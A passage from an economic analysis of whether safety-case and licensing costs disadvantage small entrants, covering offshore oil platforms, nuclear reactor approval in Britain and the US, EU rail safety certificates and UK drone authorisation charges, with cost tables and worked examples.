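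HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, published in 2020, estimated what this had cost. HSE asked firms whether its original forecasts had been about right, then questioned some of the firms in workshops and interviews. The firms that replied had moved about 135 of the 320 installations. HSE's best estimate was £140,000 for each production installation (with a range of £57,000 to £220,000) and £120,000 for each drilling rig or other non-production installation. The total was about £43 million, against a forecast of £66 million.

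These are one-off costs. HSE thought it was too early to measure continuing costs and left them for its next review, dated July 2025. Some firms expected the continuing costs to fall now that they knew what the regulator wanted. But *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), the evidence report for the earlier review, reports that firms and inspectors also felt that safety cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use.

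The regulator charges firms for the time it spends on assessment. The charge averaged £8,100 per installation, or about 6 per cent of the cost of moving a production platform, although some assessments cost several tens of thousands of pounds. HSE noted that assessments took less time as inspectors and firms became familiar with the new submissions. A newcomer that needs more rounds of questions will therefore pay more, but at these rates the sum is minor.

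### One platform or twenty

The new rules included one cost that clearly falls on the company rather than on each platform. Each firm had to write a corporate major accident prevention policy, a high-level statement of how its leadership controls the risk of major accidents. HSE estimated the cost at about £49,000 per company, which is about £2,450 per installation for a firm with twenty installations but the full amount for a firm with only one.

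The other items averaged £129,000 for a production platform. If those were the same for both firms, the small one would pay £178,000 per platform and the large one £131,000. The small firm's cost would be 35 per cent higher, and all of the difference would come from a policy that the 2015 rules introduced.

Other costs probably varied with firm size too. Firms had to describe how they managed safety and the environment together, which HSE had forecast would cost £9,100 per installation. Some larger firms said it cost them less because they could copy the description from their first few platforms to the others. Smaller firms found it a large, complex task that took time and staff. One firm put the cost at £1,500 per installation, and three others at between £20,000 and £30,000. Firms reported similar savings on emergency response arrangements and independent equipment checks, where the work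 for one platform made the next one easier.

The last two columns of the table use these answers to illustrate how wide the gap could be. They assume that the small firm pays £25,000 to describe its management system and the large one £1,500. They also assume that the large firm spends only £2,000 per platform on telling its staff about the changes, as one of the largest respondents said it had.

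| Cost per production platform (£ thousand) | One platform, average costs | Twenty platforms, average costs | One platform, wider gap | Twenty platforms, wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response arrangements | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Independent verification | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Reviewing and updating the safety case | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Informing staff | 23 | 23 | 23 | 2 |
| Management system description | 11 | 11 | 25 | 1.5 |
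| Corporate policy | 49 | 2.5 | 49 | 2.5 |
| Total | 178 | 131 | 192 | 101 |

With the wider gap, the small firm pays almost twice as much per platform, so economies of scale in compliance can be large in relative terms. The difference is about £91,000 per platform, or roughly £8,500 a year when spread over 25 years at 8 per cent interest. On a platform producing a million barrels a year, that is less than a penny a barrel, which is unlikely to have kept any oil company out of the North Sea.

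The wider gap is based on very few survey answers. One of the larger firms said the forecast for the management system was too low, which is the opposite of what the copying explanation predicts. HSE concluded that there was some evidence for splitting this cost by firm size but no solid numerical basis for the split, and it published a single range of £1,500 to £20,000 for all firms. A survey with more small operators might have found a clearer pattern or a larger gap.

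Small firms may also pay more because they have to hire consultants. Some respondents said that using a small in-house team had kept their costs below the forecast, and that consultants would have raised them. An operator with twenty platforms can move such a team from one to the next, but a firm with only one might struggle to keep the team busy once the regulator has accepted its safety case.

### Starting from nothing

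The £140,000 figure is the cost of amending a case that the regulator had already accepted, whereas an entrant has to write a whole case. The 1990s average of £570,000 is a better guide to an entrant's cost, but it is thirty years old and comes from a time when nobody had written a safety case before.

An amendment to *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* that took effect in April 2026 requires operators in offshore hydrogen production and carbon storage to have safety cases, as HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* explains. HSE's *Options assessment* estimated that compliance would cost between £590,000 and £2.1 million a year for each offshore hydrogen installation, at least ten times the £53,000 a year calculated above for a 1990s oil platform.

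The comparison isn't fair because the hydrogen estimate covers a wider package of changes, including extended rules on fire protection, wells and installation design. Part of the money would probably go on equipment, as most of the 1990s spending did. HSE described the analysis as early, and its *Regulatory proposals for Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and offshore hydrogen production* (2025) invited the industry to use the figures in responding to the plans. But even the low end would be a serious expense for a small pilot plant with little to sell. An oil company moving into hydrogen would face the same rules, but it would already have a management system and a safety department. If the regime deters anyone offshore, it is more likely to be a start-up in a new industry like this than an oil producer.

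### The firms that did not answer

All these figures are limited because they come mostly from larger, established firms. Three smaller companies dropped out of the 1995 survey because their managers couldn't spare the time. If safety cases were part of what kept those managers busy, the survey missed the firms that the regime burdened most. The researchers said future studies might need to pay particular attention to smaller companies.

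The 2020 review did little to fill the gap. Of its 27 respondents, 17 had at least 250 employees, and only two had just one production installation. Four had fewer than 50 employees, but it isn't clear how many of those were operators, because the respondents also included trade associations and an independent verifier. Burger stated that the 2015 changes did not affect small businesses at all. That may be right if it means that hardly any operators are that small, but it doesn't explain why. The reason could be the cost of a platform, the safety rules, or something else.

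The government normally assesses how a new rule will affect small firms, but rules derived from European law were exempt from this assessment, according to RPC's *Implementation of Directive 2013/30/EU on the safety of oil and gas operations* (2015), an opinion from the committee that checks official cost estimates. The only part of the package that needed the assessment concerned gas storage, where one or two operators may have had fewer than ten employees. HSE decided not to exempt those operators from the rules, because the hazard was too great and they already met the standards.

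HSE's count of 72 duty holders doesn't show whether the regime kept firms out either, because it combines firms that were in the North Sea before Piper Alpha with any that arrived since. The count was close to the 75 that HSE expected, but there were 320 installations instead of the expected 386. HSE attributed this shortfall partly to falling production and the closure of old platforms, which would have happened under any safety regime.

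To detect an effect on entry, one would need to know when each operator arrived and whether arrivals slowed after 1993 by more than the oil price and the supply of licences can explain. One would also need to know whether each operator bought or built its platform. A newcomer that buys a working platform also gets the engineering analysis behind its safety case and mainly has to add its own management system, while one that builds a platform has to pay for the whole safety case. These data would still leave out firms that considered the British North Sea and decided to invest elsewhere, and HSE did not ask those firms why in either of its surveys.

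## Expertise and delay: licensing new nuclear reactor designs

HSE's surveys measured what firms spent on offshore safety cases. Most of those firms already had a platform, an income and people who knew the regulator, but the developer of a new nuclear reactor may have none of these. Much of the developer's disadvantage comes from having to find specialists, create evidence and wait for years, which spending figures alone don't capture.

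Britain requires safety cases for nuclear plants, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges them by the same test of reasonable practicability that applies offshore. The United States relies more on detailed technical rules. In both countries, a developer must prove its reactor safe before it can sell any power.

### What a developer needs before its first sale

A British developer needs a nuclear site licence before it starts building. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) explains that ONR assesses the applicant's technical and organisational capability, its arrangements for meeting 36 standard conditions, and the site. The firm must therefore build a competent operating organisation years before it has a reactor to run. It also needs safety cases for construction, commissioning and operation, an environmental permit, planning consent, and a government decision that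 the benefits of this type of reactor outweigh the harm from its radiation.

The people who can do this work are scarce. Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, puts the British nuclear workforce at about 96,000 and the number needed by the early 2030s at about 120,000. To fill that gap and replace people who retire or leave, the industry has to recruit about 40,000 people in five years. Fingleton expects critical shortages of safety case experts in particular.

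A shortage of experts raises wages for every firm, but an incumbent mainly has to keep its team, while an entrant has to hire one away from other firms when it has no revenue. The entrant can use consultants instead, though Fingleton complains that complicated safety cases have sustained a consultancy business with little incentive to finish quickly.

Test data can be harder to get than staff. A reactor's safety case relies on computer codes that predict, for example, how hot the fuel will get if a pump fails, and the regulator wants experimental evidence that the predictions are right. Developers of water-cooled reactors can draw on decades of experiments and operating records. A firm that wants to cool its reactor with molten salt may have to build its own test rigs, and few research reactors can expose materials to the conditions it needs to study. The best evidence would come from running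 the reactor, which the firm is not allowed to do without a licence.

One way around this is to prove the design in stages, starting with tests that use no nuclear fuel, then a small reactor, then a full-sized one. Each stage supplies evidence for the next, but working in stages adds years of spending before the first commercial sale.

### What an established vendor can reuse

An established vendor starts with analyses that a regulator has already accepted, computer codes it has checked against experiments, and records from working plants. The French state company EDF is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, and Sizewell C in Suffolk will use the same design. According to Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform*, reusing the version adapted for Hinkley should save Sizewell "tens of thousands of hours" of engineering. At an assumed £100 an hour, 50,000 hours would cost only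 £5 million, so Sizewell probably gains more from not having to reopen the arguments behind the design.

EDF based Hinkley on its plant at Flamanville, which has two separate control systems to protect the reactor. To meet British expectations, EDF added a third that does not use computers. Fingleton reports that the third system required 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor, control panels twice the size, and two extra floors in the buildings that house the safety systems. Designing it took more than a decade, and the changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost.

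A vendor established in one country may still have to redo much of its safety case in another. Fingleton found that British regulators rarely recognise foreign decisions and often expect new tests of components with a good safety record abroad. This reduces a foreign incumbent's advantage over a start-up, but only by making the incumbent's entry more expensive too.

A firm can also lose regulatory approval after work has begun. At Winfrith, a closed reactor site in Dorset, the operator had spent four years removing asbestos under an approved plan when a change of regulators led to the plan's withdrawal. The operator had to get its own asbestos licence, although its contractor already held one and the method of working stayed the same. The 12-month delay cost about £4 million in staff and contractors and another £4.5 million because the next phase started late. Winfrith's owner, a public body,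 could absorb the loss, but a small firm might have run out of money.

### Britain's generic design assessment

A vendor can ask ONR and the environmental regulators to assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. This generic design assessment is voluntary, though a vendor needs a minister's approval to enter it. The regulators first agree the scope, then assess the fundamentals and finally the detail. A successful vendor knows its design is broadly acceptable before a customer commits to building it, but must pay for the assessment before it has that customer. The plant's operator still needs a site licence.

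Full assessments have usually taken about five years. EDF's ran from 2007 to 2012, Hitachi-GE's from 2013 to 2017, and the one for a Chinese design, backed by EDF and China General Nuclear, from 2017 to 2022. All of these applicants could fund the wait with income from their other businesses.

ONR hired the consultancy NERA to examine the economic effects of its work. Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) interviewed inspectors and regulated firms for the resulting report, *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*. They called ONR an impressive safety regulator. The vendors they interviewed agreed that assessing a design once, before choosing sites, was likely to save money. ONR had also found problems that other countries' regulators had missed, which reactor designers then fixed worldwide. Radov and colleagues did not estimate the total cost of nuclear regulation because they saw no meaningful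 alternative regime to compare it with.

Radov and colleagues' main criticism of design assessment was that inspectors earned credit for finding ways to reduce risk but knew nothing about the vendor's costs apart from ONR's own fees. They concluded that excessive costs were inevitable, though they could not say how large. ONR did set a maximum fee for each assessment, but it tended to charge the full amount.

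Vendors new to Britain also had to go through design assessment with inspectors they did not know, with no time to build trust. Firms at existing sites had dealt with their inspectors for years and mostly described good relationships with the senior ones. The vendors' strongest complaint was that a system meant to leave the method to them had become prescriptive in practice, with requirements that depended on the individual inspector's experience and opinions. Firms can't learn such requirements from published guidance, so experience with the regulator itself gives a firm an advantage.

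### Who can afford to argue

The study's most detailed case involved a filtered vent, which relieves pressure inside a reactor building after a severe accident. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, ONR wanted EDF's Hinkley subsidiary to show that its reactor did not need one. Settling the question took three years, although ONR assessed the finished safety case in about three months. Before that, the subsidiary had to analyse sequences of events expected only once in one to ten billion years, which it thought excessive.

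EDF's subsidiary won the argument, and Radov and colleagues report that making it cost less than the vent would have. They found no other case in which a firm had challenged the clear wishes of ONR's inspectors. A start-up with a year's funding left might have installed the vent whether or not the reactor needed it. An entrant short of funds can therefore end up with a more expensive plant as well as a longer wait.

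The Hinkley subsidiary also described about 300 meetings a year with the regulator, typically with ten people at each, or about 3,000 attendances a year before any travel or preparation. Another of the study's sources suggested that the company wanted frequent contact so that ONR would have the information it needed to keep construction on schedule. A start-up with a hundred employees could hardly keep up that many meetings while also designing a reactor.

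The most direct evidence that costs drove small firms out came from another part of ONR's work, its assessment of packages for transporting radioactive materials used outside the nuclear power industry. ONR's fees appeared to be too high for at least some of the small companies that design these packages to continue. But Radov and colleagues spoke to only a few such firms, and ONR (2018) objected that some of their findings, especially on transport, rested on very small samples or one person's opinion. ONR still accepted the study's five main recommendations, which included learning more about the costs its decisions impose.

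### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a start-up has spent £300 million on its reactor design when the regulator asks for another year of analysis. Its investors require a return of 15 per cent a year, and its team costs £40 million a year. An established vendor in the same position needs a return of 8 per cent and can move three quarters of its team to other projects.

| Cost of one year's delay (£ million) | Start-up, capital at 15% | Start-up, capital at 8% | Established vendor, capital at 8% |
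|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the £300 million already spent | 45 | 24 | 24 |
| Staff kept on during the delay | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 64 | 34 |

The delay costs the start-up two and a half times as much as it costs the established vendor. Economists dispute whether entrants pay more for capital, but even if both pay 8 per cent, the start-up loses nearly twice as much because its engineers have no other project to work on.

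The £45 million is a return that investors forgo, but the start-up has to find the £40 million in cash that year. If its last funding round covered 18 months and the review takes 30, it has to raise more money before it has an approval to show investors. It will probably have to accept poor terms, and it may not be able to raise the money.

Delay is far more expensive once construction has started. If the owner has already spent £5 billion on a plant, a year's delay at an 8 per cent rate of return costs £400 million in returns alone. A long design review can therefore be worth its cost if it prevents changes during construction and the vendor can stay in business until the review ends.

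Export licensing causes delays that have little to do with the safety argument. One vendor told Fingleton's taskforce that it waited 241 days for a British licence to export to Norway and 203 days for one to Canada. ONR took two years to get an export licence for its work with the American regulator. Fingleton notes that these procedures are a particular problem for new entrants and smaller companies.

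### NuScale and newer American firms

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design through a formal rule. A company that wants to build the reactor then refers to the certified design in its licence application and doesn't have to prove those parts again. As Fingleton explains, the vendor must submit an essentially complete design, leaving out only what depends on the site.

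NuScale Power, an Oregon company founded in 2007, was the first to get a small modular reactor through this process. It applied at the end of 2016 with about 12,000 pages, and gave the NRC's auditors access to more than two million pages of supporting material. The technical review took about 42 months and ended in August 2020. NuScale said then that it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour (about 1,100 person-years, at 1,800 hours a year) to develop the information for its application. The certification rule followed in January 2023.

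Part of the $500 million paid for design and testing that NuScale would have needed even without regulation. But the company had to spend the money before it could sell a reactor, and could have recovered little of it if the NRC had refused approval.

NuScale was still a small company when it next applied, but the work the NRC had already accepted gave it some of an incumbent's advantages. It needed a new approval because it had raised the output of each reactor module from 50 to 77 megawatts. The NRC accepted the application for review in July 2023 and approved the design in May 2025, about 22 months later. This approval was legally simpler than certification, so the fairest comparison is between the technical reviews, and the second took about half as long as the first.

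Kairos Power, a Californian start-up founded in 2016, took the staged route of seeking construction permits first and operating licences later. It applied in 2021 to build Hermes, a small demonstration reactor cooled by molten salt, and received a construction permit in December 2023. In July 2023 it applied to build two similar reactors on the same site, reusing much of its earlier work, and it had that permit by November 2024. Kairos still needed operating licences to run the reactors.

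Oklo, another Californian start-up, applied for a licence in March 2020. The NRC refused the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and its safety systems. The refusal delayed Oklo by years but did not drive it out of the business. It was free to apply again, and in 2024 it raised about $300 million by listing on the stock market.

### The taskforce and shorter safety cases

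Fingleton's taskforce reported in November 2025 that British safety cases had become so long and technical that people lost sight of the most important points. It blamed regulators for asking for too much detail, and firms for adding complexity to avoid being challenged and seldom disputing what ONR asked for. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to resist.

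This matters to newcomers because ONR judges a safety case partly by what it calls relevant good practice. Fingleton argues that when firms don't challenge excessive demands, ever-higher standards become entrenched. A start-up then has to meet standards shaped by companies that could pass the cost on to customers or taxpayers, which can discourage entry even if nobody intended it.

Firms sometimes act on requirements that the regulator has not set. One firm told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like the change. The regulator said that nobody had asked it about the change.

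The taskforce made 47 recommendations. It wanted shorter safety cases, written for the people who run the plant, and a new commission to take the final decision on major nuclear projects. It also wanted decisions on new designs within two years and on site licences within a further year. ONR would normally rely on approvals from trusted foreign regulators and concentrate on risks specific to Britain or the site. This would mostly help vendors that already have an approval abroad. A start-up with a design that no regulator has approved would benefit mainly from the deadlines.

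In March 2026 the UK government published its response and accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, though Minhinick notes in *Building our nuclear nation* that it will replace some of them with alternative measures. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government made ONR the lead regulator from that month and plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. A clear definition would help firms that cannot afford to spend three years arguing over a design feature such as a vent.

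ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reported that senior executives from nuclear sites had committed to simplifying their safety cases. The regulators aim to have the new methods fully in place by mid-2027. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they hoped to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, and that interim guidance would let Sizewell C and the small modular reactor programme benefit sooner. Both are state-backed projects involving large companies, so the firms that least needed help will benefit first.

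### Lower fees and deadlines in America

Regulators' fees are the easiest part of the burden to cut, but comparing them between countries can mislead. Radov and colleagues reported that the NRC appeared to charge for eight times as many inspectors per operating reactor as ONR did. They attributed this at least partly to the American regulator doing more of the analysis itself. In Britain the reactor's owner does that work and pays for it through its own payroll, so the cost is not included in ONR's fees.

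The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors less. The agency's hourly rate for them fell from $318 to $148 in October 2025. This would save $17 million on a 100,000-hour review, a useful sum for a start-up but only about 3 per cent of what NuScale spent. Two months' delay would cancel the saving for the start-up in the table that needs a 15 per cent return.

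The Act also authorised prizes, worth up to the amount of the NRC's fees, for the first advanced reactors to reach certain milestones. The prizes weaken the incentive to wait for another firm to go first, because they compensate the first firm for some of what its rivals learn about the regulator from its experience.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The 18-month deadline should help start-ups more than the fee cut, if the NRC can meet it. But it covers only the NRC's part of the work, and NuScale spent nine years preparing before it applied. The deadline can also lead the NRC to refuse an application sooner if the evidence is incomplete.

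Another order that month allowed firms to build test reactors with the Department of Energy's approval instead of an NRC licence. By August the department had chosen 11 projects from 10 companies, most of them start-ups. The firms had to pay their own costs, so their interest suggests that licensing had held some of them back. But their interest may also reflect the unusually plentiful private money for nuclear power that year.

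### Who has entered, and who paid

Start-ups have entered reactor development on both sides of the Atlantic, so licensing has not kept all of them out. Those that got furthest had rich backers. The engineering company Fluor was NuScale's majority owner during the certification review, and the Department of Energy says it has spent more than $600 million since 2014 on NuScale's plant and other small American reactors. The department also agreed to pay up to $303 million towards Kairos's first Hermes reactor and up to about $2 billion towards the first plant from TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded. Amazon led a $500 million investment in another developer, X-energy, in 2024.

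Britain has subsidised established firms too. In 2021 it offered Rolls-Royce's small reactor business £210 million, to add to £195 million from Rolls-Royce and private investors. It later gave GE Hitachi about £33 million and Holtec about £30 million to help get their designs through the assessment. If companies of that size wanted help with the early costs, a small firm would struggle to pay those costs alone.

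It is less clear that the safety regime made this money necessary. A first reactor can cost billions to build, and investors would demand wealthy backers even if approval were quick and free. NuScale had its certification when it and a group of Utah power suppliers cancelled its first planned plant in November 2023. The expected price of the electricity had risen, and too few utilities had signed up to buy it.

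Licensing costs are more likely to determine which firms enter the market when reactors are small and cheap. If a firm spends £100 million getting a design approved and sells only five reactors, the approval adds £20 million to the cost of each, which could be more than the cost of building the reactor.

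## Small entrants that must prove safety: train operators and drone companies

Reactors and oil platforms cost so much that few small firms would try to build them, whatever the safety rules. Railways and drones are better places to look for an effect of safety case costs on entry. A freight company can start with a leased locomotive, and a drone company with equipment that fits in a van. Public bodies have also kept some count of the firms in both sectors.

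### From safety cases to certificates on the railways

For decades, most European countries each had a single state company that ran both the track and the trains. It employed nearly all the trained drivers and railway engineers, and the national safety rules had developed around its equipment. When governments let other companies run trains, the old monopoly's trains already met those rules. A newcomer had to learn the rules, find suitable trains and staff, and prove that it could operate safely on a network it had never used.

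When Britain split up its state railway in the 1990s, Railtrack took over the track and separate companies ran the trains. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 required each train operator to prepare a safety case and get Railtrack to accept it. Railtrack needed the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to accept its own. Railtrack charged train operators for using its track and did not compete with them, so it had little reason to keep new ones out. In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. New regulations in 2000 made HSE, instead of Railtrack, responsible for accepting operators' safety cases.

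In 2006 Britain replaced these safety cases with safety certificates to comply with a 2004 European directive. An operator gets its certificate by showing that its safety management system meets a common list of requirements. It still has to assess its risks, but no longer needs a regulator to accept a full safety case.

The European certificate originally had two parts. Part A covered the management system and was valid throughout the EU. Part B covered the rules of a particular network, so an operator needed a separate one for each country. National authorities had four months to decide after receiving all the information they had asked for.

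A certificate covers a company, whereas an offshore safety case covers an installation. An operator needs a certificate whether it has two locomotives or two hundred, so the cost per train should fall much faster with size than the cost per platform does in the North Sea.

### What a certificate cost

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2013) estimated these costs while preparing the Fourth Railway Package of reforms. A freight operator's first certificate cost about €21,000 on average, excluding the authority's fee. Fees averaged about €20,000 in the 15 older member states and €3,000 in the 12 that had joined since 2004. The Commission warned that it had very little data on certification costs.

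Suppose a small freight company in one of the older member states ran two locomotives and paid both averages, a total of €41,000. Spread over five years, the longest a certificate could last, that would be €4,100 a year for each locomotive. The Commission put the cost of leasing a locomotive at about €30,000 a month, or €360,000 a year, so the certificate would add just over 1 per cent.

Some operators paid far more. In one country, which the Commission did not name, they spent two person-years on the application and up to €70,000 on administration and advice. If a person-year costs €80,000, the total is up to €230,000, or more than 6 per cent of the lease cost for the same two locomotives. The operators' representatives called this a high barrier to entry, particularly for small firms.

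Waiting could also cost more than the application. Authorities took five or six months on average to process an application, not counting the operator's own preparation. A firm that leased a locomotive five months too early would lose €150,000, more than three times the €41,000 cost of a typical certificate.

The longest queue came when certificates became compulsory on 1 January 2011. A month before the deadline, one country's authority had dealt with only 114 of 348 requests. It let companies that had applied in time keep running their trains. This protected existing operators, as the offshore transition period had, but would not have helped a company that had not yet started.

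If fees kept many firms out, entrants should have done better where fees were low. The European Commission published both the fee and the entrants' share of rail freight in 2010 for 16 countries. Entrants averaged 28 per cent of the market in the nine countries that charged less than €5,000, and 22 per cent in the other seven, including Hungary, where the fee ranged from €3,600 to €6,900. The gap is small compared with the differences within each group. Entrants had 2 per cent of the market in Slovakia, which charged €100, and 40 per cent in the Netherlands, which charged €30,000.

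This comparison is weak evidence about small companies, though. The Commission counted a railway from one member state as a new entrant when it started running trains in another, so some of these entrants may have been large companies with plenty of engineers. Market share also doesn't measure the number of entrants.

### Vehicles, track and the regulator's staff

Getting approval for the trains cost much more than certifying the company. Authorising a new type of locomotive in its first country cost about €6 million and took two years. Each further country cost about €916,000 and took another 11 months.

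These costs apply to a type of locomotive, so the cost per locomotive here too falls as more are built. Manufacturers made only about five locomotives of each type in 2007 and 2008, which works out at €1.2 million per locomotive for the first authorisation. The Commission expected them to make 32 of each type by 2025, which would reduce the figure to under €190,000. A small operator can avoid most of this cost by leasing a common model that the country has already approved, if one is available.

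The Commission expected the reform option it judged most beneficial to save operators €502 million between 2015 and 2025. Certification accounted for only about €2 million of that, or less than 0.5 per cent. The share is so low partly because the Commission left out the value of faster certificates. It thought vehicle approval usually caused the delay, but a firm whose trains were already approved would have gained from a faster certificate.

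Other obstacles were unrelated to proving safety. In 2013 EU law still let countries close their domestic passenger services to competitors. In one country, the company that managed the track refused to let an entrant test its trains until the transport ministry intervened.

Some entrants complained that authorities used safety rules to protect the national railway. Poland's authority refused to accept Class 66 locomotives, which already ran in Britain and France, because a national rule required the driver's seat to be on the right and theirs was on the left. The European Commission rejected the rule and told the authority to accept the locomotives.

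About half the technical staff of the French safety authority were seconded from SNCF, the state railway. The authority denied that this made them biased, and experienced railway engineers were hard to find elsewhere. But an entrant could reasonably worry about sending its plans to people who might soon return to its largest competitor. Several operators told the Commission's consultants that they had not appealed against decisions because they feared trouble with later applications.

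The European Rail Freight Association (ERFA), which represents new entrants, said in a 2009 letter that some countries' safety certification was "abused as an instrument to foreclose the national market". ERFA had an interest in saying so, and the Commission collected much of its other evidence from companies with similar complaints. The locomotive dispute is stronger evidence because the Commission examined the rule and overturned it.

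### One certificate for several countries

Since June 2019, a train operator working in more than one country has applied to a single body, the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), for one certificate instead of several national ones, according to EIM, an association of companies that manage railway tracks. National authorities still check the parts of an application that concern their own networks.

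ERA's *Fees and charges* sets the agency's charge for an application from January 2026 at €487 plus €282 for each hour of work, and the national authorities add their own costs. For an application that takes 100 hours, the agency would charge about €28,700. Small and medium-sized firms can ask for 20 per cent off the agency's charge, which would reduce it to about €22,950. The hourly rate should favour an operator with a simple business, but a newcomer that submits a poor application will pay for the extra time the agency spends on it.

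A company that operates in only one country can apply to the national authority instead, and the EU fee rules published on EUR-Lex (2024) do not cover that application. The Czech Rail Authority charges a flat 5,000 crowns, or roughly €200, while an operator that crosses a border may pay tens of thousands of euros in regulatory fees.

The single certificate hasn't made the process simple. The European Commission published an evaluation of ERA in November 2025. Railway Pro's *EU review calls for stronger, better-resourced ERA* reported that the evaluation found certification complex and time-consuming, and that ERA's resources had not kept up with its work. ERA emphasised the evaluation's finding that the agency was fit for purpose. The number of certificates is a poor guide to whether entry has become easier, because one certificate can now replace several and the total could fall while the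 number of operators rises.

ERFA, the entrants' association, thought market access was a larger problem than safety certification. In *The political pillar of the 4th Railway Package*, it welcomed the technical reforms, including the single certificate, but complained that the market access reforms had strengthened state-run companies. A 2025 report to the Council of the European Union found that obstacles to a single railway market remained, and that late national legislation, the pandemic and the energy crisis had made it impossible so far to judge the effect of the market reforms.

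### Britain's drone safety case and its replacement

British drone operators need permission from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) for flights that are riskier than the general rules allow but don't require full certification like an airliner's. Until 2025, an operator that wanted to fly beyond the pilot's sight, for example, normally had to submit an Operating Safety Case. sUAS News' *Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better* describes its three volumes: an operations manual, a description of the aircraft and its systems, and a risk assessment. Together they had to show that the operator had identified the hazards and made the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

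In April 2025 the CAA introduced the UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a British version of a method developed by an international group of aviation regulators. The operator first estimates how many people could be under the flight and how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. These estimates, adjusted for any safety measures, give the operation a level from I to VI, called its SAIL. The operator then supplies evidence on a set list of safety objectives, and the evidence must be stronger at higher levels. The operator has less freedom to construct its own argument but knows in advance what to cover.

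The CAA assesses a SORA application in two stages. It first checks whether the operator has worked out the right level, then examines the evidence. CAA's *Charges for a UK SORA-based Operational Authorisation* explains that the operator pays £2,422 for the first stage and owes nothing more if it withdraws or the CAA refuses the application at that stage. At the highest levels, where the total charge is £17,300, a firm with an unusual design can therefore get a first answer for about a seventh of the full price, though it cannot recover that money.

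### What the charges mean for a small firm

The table compares the charges in the CAA's official scheme from April 2026 (CAA, 2026) with a firm's annual revenue of £100,000. The 2024/25 figures for the old safety case come from sUAS News.

| Type of application | First charge | Share of revenue | Charge for repeating it unchanged | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Safety Case, standard (2024/25) | £2,185 | 2.2% | £625 | 0.6% |
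| SORA level I | £2,422 | 2.4% | £2,422 | 2.4% |
| SORA level II | £3,806 | 3.8% | £3,806 | 3.8% |
| SORA level III | £10,380 | 10.4% | £6,910 | 6.9% |
| SORA level IV | £13,840 | 13.8% | £9,214 | 9.2% |
| SORA levels V and VI | £17,300 | 17.3% | £11,517 | 11.5% |

If this firm keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit, the first level III charge is slightly more than a year's profit. It is also more than the price of a £10,000 drone. A firm with £1 million of revenue pays the same amount, about 1 per cent of its revenue. This charge alone could stop a small business from starting, even before it pays anyone to write the application.

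The increase is largest for firms that already had permission. The first charge is 74 per cent higher, but the repeat charge is about six times as high, and operators pay it each year after the first because an authorisation lasts 12 months. Over five years at these rates, an operator would have paid £4,685 for the old safety case and would pay £19,030 at level II.

Under the old charges, an established operator paid £1,560 less each year than a newcomer. The reform ended that discount at levels I and II, which made staying in business more expensive and removed one advantage incumbents had over entrants. At level III and above, established operators still pay a third less.

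That lower charge applies only if nothing has changed except minor administrative details, such as the company name. An operator that changes its procedures or the nature of its flights must submit a new SORA application at full price. A young firm trying out new services will probably have to pay the full price more often than an established firm that flies the same routes every year.

Inexperienced applicants can also pay more. The level II charge covers 11 hours of the CAA's time, and each further hour costs £346. If an unclear application takes 10 more hours, the bill nearly doubles. The CAA gives the first 90 minutes of advice free, but a newcomer that needs 10 hours of advice would pay £3,114 for the rest.

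A larger operator may be able to avoid repeated applications by getting a Light UAS Certificate, which can allow it to approve some of its own flights. The certificate costs £6,933 at first and £2,423 to repeat, plus any extra hours. After the first year, that is much less than the £6,910 fee for repeating a level III application. But the CAA must trust the company's organisation to make safety decisions, which is unlikely for a firm with one pilot.

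Many small operators don't need SORA, because the CAA has already done the risk assessment for some common types of flight and the operator only has to follow the CAA's conditions. Permission through this route costs £524 or £2,288, depending on how much the CAA has to check. An aerial photographer may therefore pay little, while a start-up planning long-distance deliveries has to pay the full SORA charges.

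### Why the charges rose

The SORA charges match the assessment time they cover. Level III costs £10,380, which is the £346 hourly rate multiplied by the 30 hours of assessment included. The CAA says it sets the charges to cover assessment, later oversight and enforcement, and that it intends to increase its oversight substantially. The old standard fee was the same for simple and complex safety cases, so operators with simple cases may have been subsidising the others. According to heliguy's *UK CAA releases 2025/26 Scheme of Charges for drone operators*, the lowest SORA level initially cost £2,185, the same as the old standard fee.

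Operators persuaded the CAA to cut its proposed charges for level II and above by 12.5 per cent in March 2025, after a consultation. The trade association ARPAS-UK still objected that the CAA had not properly explained the increases. It also wanted a single authorisation to cover many locations, which matters a great deal to small firms. A surveyor who needs a new level II authorisation for each site pays £3,806 a site, compared with about £76 if one authorisation covers 50 sites.

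The article in sUAS News is harsher. Its author, who signs as "Not a UAS Consultant", argues that SORA has split one coherent safety case into many separate documents, and that many operators can't complete it without a consultant. The author also calls the CAA's charges a barrier to entry for small operators, manufacturers and start-ups. This is one operator's view, and the article doesn't give consultants' prices or identify a firm that gave up. Its cost comparison also leaves out the cheaper route for common flights. But the charges it quotes for 2026/27 match the CAA's scheme.

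### Firms that never applied

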